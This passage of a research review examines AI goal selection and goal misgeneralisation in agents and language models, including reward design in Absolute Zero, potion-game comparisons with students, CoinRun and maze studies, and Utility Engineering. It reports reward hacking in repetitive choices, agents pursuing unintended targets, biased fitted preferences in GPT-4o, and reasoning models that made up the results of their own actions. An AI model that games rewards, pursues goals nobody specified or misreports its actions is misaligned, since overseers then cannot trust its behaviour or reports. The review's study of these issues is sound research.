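4. The model learns from two rewards. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

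If the model attempts each puzzle eight times, the setter's reward is 0.875 for a puzzle solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times. The setter gets no reward for puzzles that are trivial or currently too hard for the model.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a way to maximise learning progress, but the reward measures difficulty at a single moment, so lucky guesses can inflate it. If a puzzle asks for the last digit of a calculation too long for the model to work out, a guess is right one time in ten. With eight attempts, the setter would receive an average reward of about 0.47, nearly as much as for a puzzle the model can solve half the time (0.50). Practising on the last-digit puzzle would teach the model little or nothing.

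The researchers tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only Python puzzles. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a large amount of text and code.

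Learning to set better puzzles accounted for only a small part of the improvement. With a general-purpose model, full training raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained the model only to solve puzzles, not to set them, it still reached 45.4. It did worse when it was not shown earlier puzzles while setting new ones (43.8) or when every puzzle involved finding the output (43.3). This suggests that variety mattered more than the reward for well-judged difficulty, though the comparison covers only one model.

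### Language models left to choose

Some newer agents let a language model choose their goals in response to a prompt. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent of the same name that consults a tree of its skills when it decides what to explore. By default, a timer starts this process every six minutes with a fixed prompt, and the agent plans new tasks if none are waiting.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task. The researchers ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, restarted each agent whenever it finished a response, and let it keep memories between cycles. The prompt told the agents they could do what they wanted, but it also described them as designed for continuous exploration and required them to choose what to explore. An agent that explored was therefore at least partly following instructions.

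Systems like OMNI rely on a language model to judge what people would find interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that nobody had tested this assumption by directly comparing how people and models choose goals over time. They used a text version of the potion game to compare the 175 students with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

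GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded at making potions more often than the students during the learning phase, but their scores fell sharply in the final test, when they could no longer choose the potion. The students succeeded on 40 per cent of learning trials and 64 per cent of test trials. The two models tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it, as a few of the students had. Claude did poorly in both phases. Gemini did almost perfectly on the test and chose goals more like a person than the other models did.

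GPT-5, Qwen3 and Claude also preferred the easier, two-ingredient potions. The students chose these 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 67 per cent expected if they had chosen evenly among all six potions. Unlike people, three of the models favoured whichever potion came first in the list.

Most of the models, including Gemini, also chose a narrower range of goals than the students, whose choices were about as varied as an even choice among 5.3 potions. Runs of the same model were also much alike, whereas the students differed a great deal from one another, so a researcher who replaced the students with 175 runs of one model would miss most of the differences between people.

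Asking some models to reason step by step reduced the gap between learning and test scores for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but didn't make the models' choices human-like overall. Neither asking models to act as student participants nor replacing the potions with invented words had much effect. The study's conclusions also held when GPT-5.4 played the original online game.

Molinaro and colleagues say the repetition indicates reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to get positive feedback. That claim seems a little strong, because nobody had asked the models to learn every recipe. The main test also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, and newer models may choose differently. But for an agent that is meant to learn, the fall in test scores is a more serious problem than the difference from people, because it will learn little new if it keeps choosing what it can already do.

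### What the designer still decides

Colas and colleagues classify 27 systems that choose their own goals. In 12 of them, designers fixed both how the agent represents goals and how it scores them. Nine others learned at least part of the representation but had a fixed scoring function, and only six learned both. Even in those six, designers chose the rule for sampling goals, such as a preference for diverse ones.

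The newer training systems divide the work differently, but people still made several of the main decisions:

| System | Who supplies the goals | Who or what judges success | What the designers chose to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | The researchers | The text world | Changing performance |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three kinds of Python puzzle | Software that runs the code | Puzzles the model solves occasionally |

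*Is this machine playing?* (2026) similarly argues that in earlier agents, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. It instead examines whether a language-model agent starts setting its own activities when no stage of the program calls for it. The study uses a world created after the model was trained, and tests whether the activities help the agent with goals it has not seen before.

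Whether an agent sets its own goals also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a 2020 system for playing Atari games, has a component that sets how much weight exploration gets relative to the game's score before each episode. Its creators did not call this choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues argue that the system is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, if the component is considered part of the agent, but not if it is considered external.

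Giving an agent a fixed preference for learning progress avoids the circularity in theories of human goal choice, but the agent then can't decide that another standard would be better.

People also decide how to evaluate the result. Researchers often test the agent on goals they kept out of training. Colas and colleagues note that this favours whatever the researchers consider relevant, so an agent could become very good at something nobody thought to test without improving its score.

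## Do trained models form goals that no one specified?

An agent's designers choose its reward, but this doesn't determine what the agent will learn to pursue. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each ball it lands in a bin, and the bin is always in the same corner of the room during training, so throwing at the bin and throwing at the corner earn the same reward. If someone moves the bin and the robot keeps hitting the corner, it has learned to throw well, but at a target nobody specified.

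"The robot is aiming for the corner" could mean two things. As a *goal attribution*, it means only that describing the robot this way predicts what it will do. As a claim about an *internal goal*, it means that something inside the robot represents the ball landing in the corner and causes the throws. Saying that a river is trying to reach the sea predicts fairly well where the water will go, but nothing in the river represents the sea.

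To support a claim that a system has a particular goal, researchers need new situations in which rival descriptions predict different behaviour, such as a room where the bin has moved. To support a claim that the goal is internal, they also have to find what represents the outcome, change it, and check that the behaviour changes to match. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why behaviour isn't enough. A system may fail to reach a goal it has because it lacks the ability, and a system with a different goal may still do what people want when that serves its own goal.

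### Good skills, wrong target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the moved-bin test on simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent earns a 10-point reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but seems to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

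"Go right" describes this agent better than "get the coin", and it fit the results of further tests better than "go to the wall at the end". But the description isn't perfect, because the agent picked up the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents miss it much less often.

Two other games show different ways that a learned goal can diverge from the intended one. In one, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. In the other game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training.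 When they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself, although the spare keys were worthless.

There is an awkward objection to calling these goals at all. An agent that runs to where the coin used to be may only have a habit, like the rat that keeps going to where the water used to be. Langosco and colleagues could reply that every level has a different layout, so a fixed sequence of movements would not get the agent to the end. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trace τ:

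p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · p(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and uses the probability of the trace if the agent were pursuing R. The second runs over possible rules for acting, d, that aren't aimed at any goal, and uses the probability of the trace under d. Both sums weight each possibility by its prior probability. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device. Suppose that "go right" had a prior probability of 0.1 and would produce the trace with probability 0.2, and that no other goal would produce it. Then p_agent is 0.02. If p_device is 0.001, the goal is the better explanation by 20 to 1.

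The answer depends on which goals and rules the researcher includes and how plausible each one is initially. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is close to the best one for many reward functions that rarely give a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, and extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. All three are tests of goal attribution because they examine only what the system does.

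Arghal and colleagues have since found something similar, though weaker, in a language model. They told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were wrong, but 75 per cent of those were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

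The instructions didn't call for this bias towards keys, but it is doubtful that the bias amounts to a goal. The researchers did not train the model themselves, so they can't trace the bias to a particular reward. The model may simply have learned from text about many games that players pick up keys.

### Changing the target inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

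In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the researchers correctly predicted the mouse's choice 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances, whereas always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the path. They conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

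About halfway through the network, it represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each has 16 × 16 numbers, or *activations*, which makes 32,768 in total. In 11 channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. The network might have computed this location without using it, so the researchers changed the activations in three ways:

1. **Same location.** They replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a different maze that had the cheese in the same place. The most probable move at the point where the routes split changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes.
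2. **Different location.** They used values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The most probable move changed in 40 per cent of cases.
3. **Invented location.** They set a single activation in one channel to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

If any disturbance to these channels had the same effect, the first two results would be about equal. The third shows that the channel helps steer the mouse and doesn't merely reflect where it is going. But the researchers couldn't send the mouse everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

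But the reward specified the cheese as the target. The unspecified target is the corner, and the evidence for it is still only behavioural. It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal. It may have had the same effect as moving the cheese in the picture, which changes where the network detects the cheese but not the network's tendency to head there. By Elliot and Fryer's definition, a system that only reacts to what is in front of it has no goal, so evidence of an internal goal should involve something that hasn't happened yet.

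### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network on puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to plan even though it had no built-in model for predicting the effects of its actions.

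The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so their accuracy depended on what the network had already computed. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes sometimes changed when the initial route wouldn't work, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

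A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. A probe has a list of numbers, w, for each answer it can give. Adding w to the activations for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer:

new activations = old activations + w

They added the numbers for "never" along the short route, and the numbers for the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random numbers of similar overall size. They tried 200 levels of each type and edited each of the network's three layers separately:

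| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely from one set of random numbers to another, so the control is imprecise. But the gap is still large enough to reject the idea that any edit of this size would have the same effect. The result is good evidence that the network represents future moves and that these representations guide what the player does, which the maze study didn't show.

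However, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The edits changed how they got there but not the goal, which the reward had specified. To show an internal goal that nobody specified, researchers would need to start with a network that has learned the wrong goal, such as the CoinRun agent, find what represents that goal, and make the network pursue a different one.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, and several planned moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. After the model had reasoned in words, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Finding the goal inside the model is unsurprising because the prompt had stated it, and decoding it doesn't show that the model's representation of the goal caused its moves.

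### Consistent preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Utility Engineering*, that language models already have value systems in a meaningful sense. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They asked most questions ten times and put the options in both orders.

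They then looked for a set of utilities that could explain the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

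The utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. A ranking therefore predicts the answers well.

A model's answers may depend on the wording and format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and surrounding the questions with pages of software code. The rankings stayed very similar, which removes much of the concern for those two models. But averaging over both orders of the options hides some of this dependence, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent rather than inconsistent.

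Format can matter more when a model has to act on its choices. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list more often than any other in all 50 runs. It chose two-ingredient potions 62 per cent of the time on average, but this varied enormously between runs, mostly from nearly always to nearly never, probably because the first potion needed two ingredients in some versions of the game and four in others. "Pick the first one" predicts Claude's choices much better than the mild preference for easy potions that the average alone might suggest. Wording also affected its success rate during learning, which rose from 7 to 45 per cent when the researchers turned the potions into acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same.

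Ranking outcomes also differs from having a goal, as Janet's craving for a mango showed. Mazeika and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are stronger evidence of goals than forced choices between A and B, but the questions were still hypothetical. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, but without an intervention, this doesn't show that the models use those utilities to choose.

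Developers probably didn't choose some of these preferences. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models acquire similar preferences from overlapping training text, and if so, nobody needed to specify them. But the ratio comes from curves fitted to many answers, and we can't infer from it what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its choice.

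### How hard models try

If a model fails at a task, it may be unable to do better or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its ability, even if that ability was poor, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

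In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and every measurement had a random error, so measuring each block several times helped. A tower of two blocks picked at random would average 15 centimetres. If a model averages 16 but could average 17 by measuring as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

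The researchers tested eight models on four such tasks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its ability allowed.

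The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general. But the score is based on the assumption that a small task reveals a model's full ability. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, and the eight models they tested are now old.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be careless, or it could be doing what that training rewarded. The score would be low in either case, so it is little evidence about goals that nobody specified.

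### People and models in the same games

Molinaro and colleagues also gave five models a fishing game that earlier researchers had used to study persistence. The player picks crabs, octopuses or fish and tries to fill a net with that animal. The amounts on offer keep changing, and switching to another animal throws away the progress so far. The table shows average results for people and for 40 runs of each model. A persistence bias of 0 is optimal, and a higher number means sticking with an animal for too long.

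| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled | Picked the best animal when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude isn't in the table because it switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Gemini's results did not differ significantly from people's on any of the three measures, but the data from the original experiment were public, so Gemini may have learned from them. Qwen3's bias was also close to people's, but it filled fewer nets, so a model can have a similar average bias and still make worse choices.

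In the potion game, Gemini again came closest to the students, choosing the same potion twice in a row 53 per cent of the time, compared with their 54 per cent. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 did so at least 93 per cent of the time. But no model searched for recipes as the students did. The students worked through the ingredients in their on-screen order about 13 times each on average, while no model averaged more than four. This method leaves less to remember, and the models didn't need this help because the prompt listed every earlier attempt. Yet they used the method no more often when the researchers cut that list short.

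GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, played the original online game through a web browser. It chose the same potion twice in a row 84 per cent of the time, but succeeded on only 27 per cent of learning trials and 18 per cent of test trials. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat its choices whether they worked or not, so a search for easy successes can't explain its behaviour. A simple tendency to repeat choices would explain which potions both models chose. Everitt and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own tests, where some models got stuck repeating the same output, which can easily be mistaken for determination.
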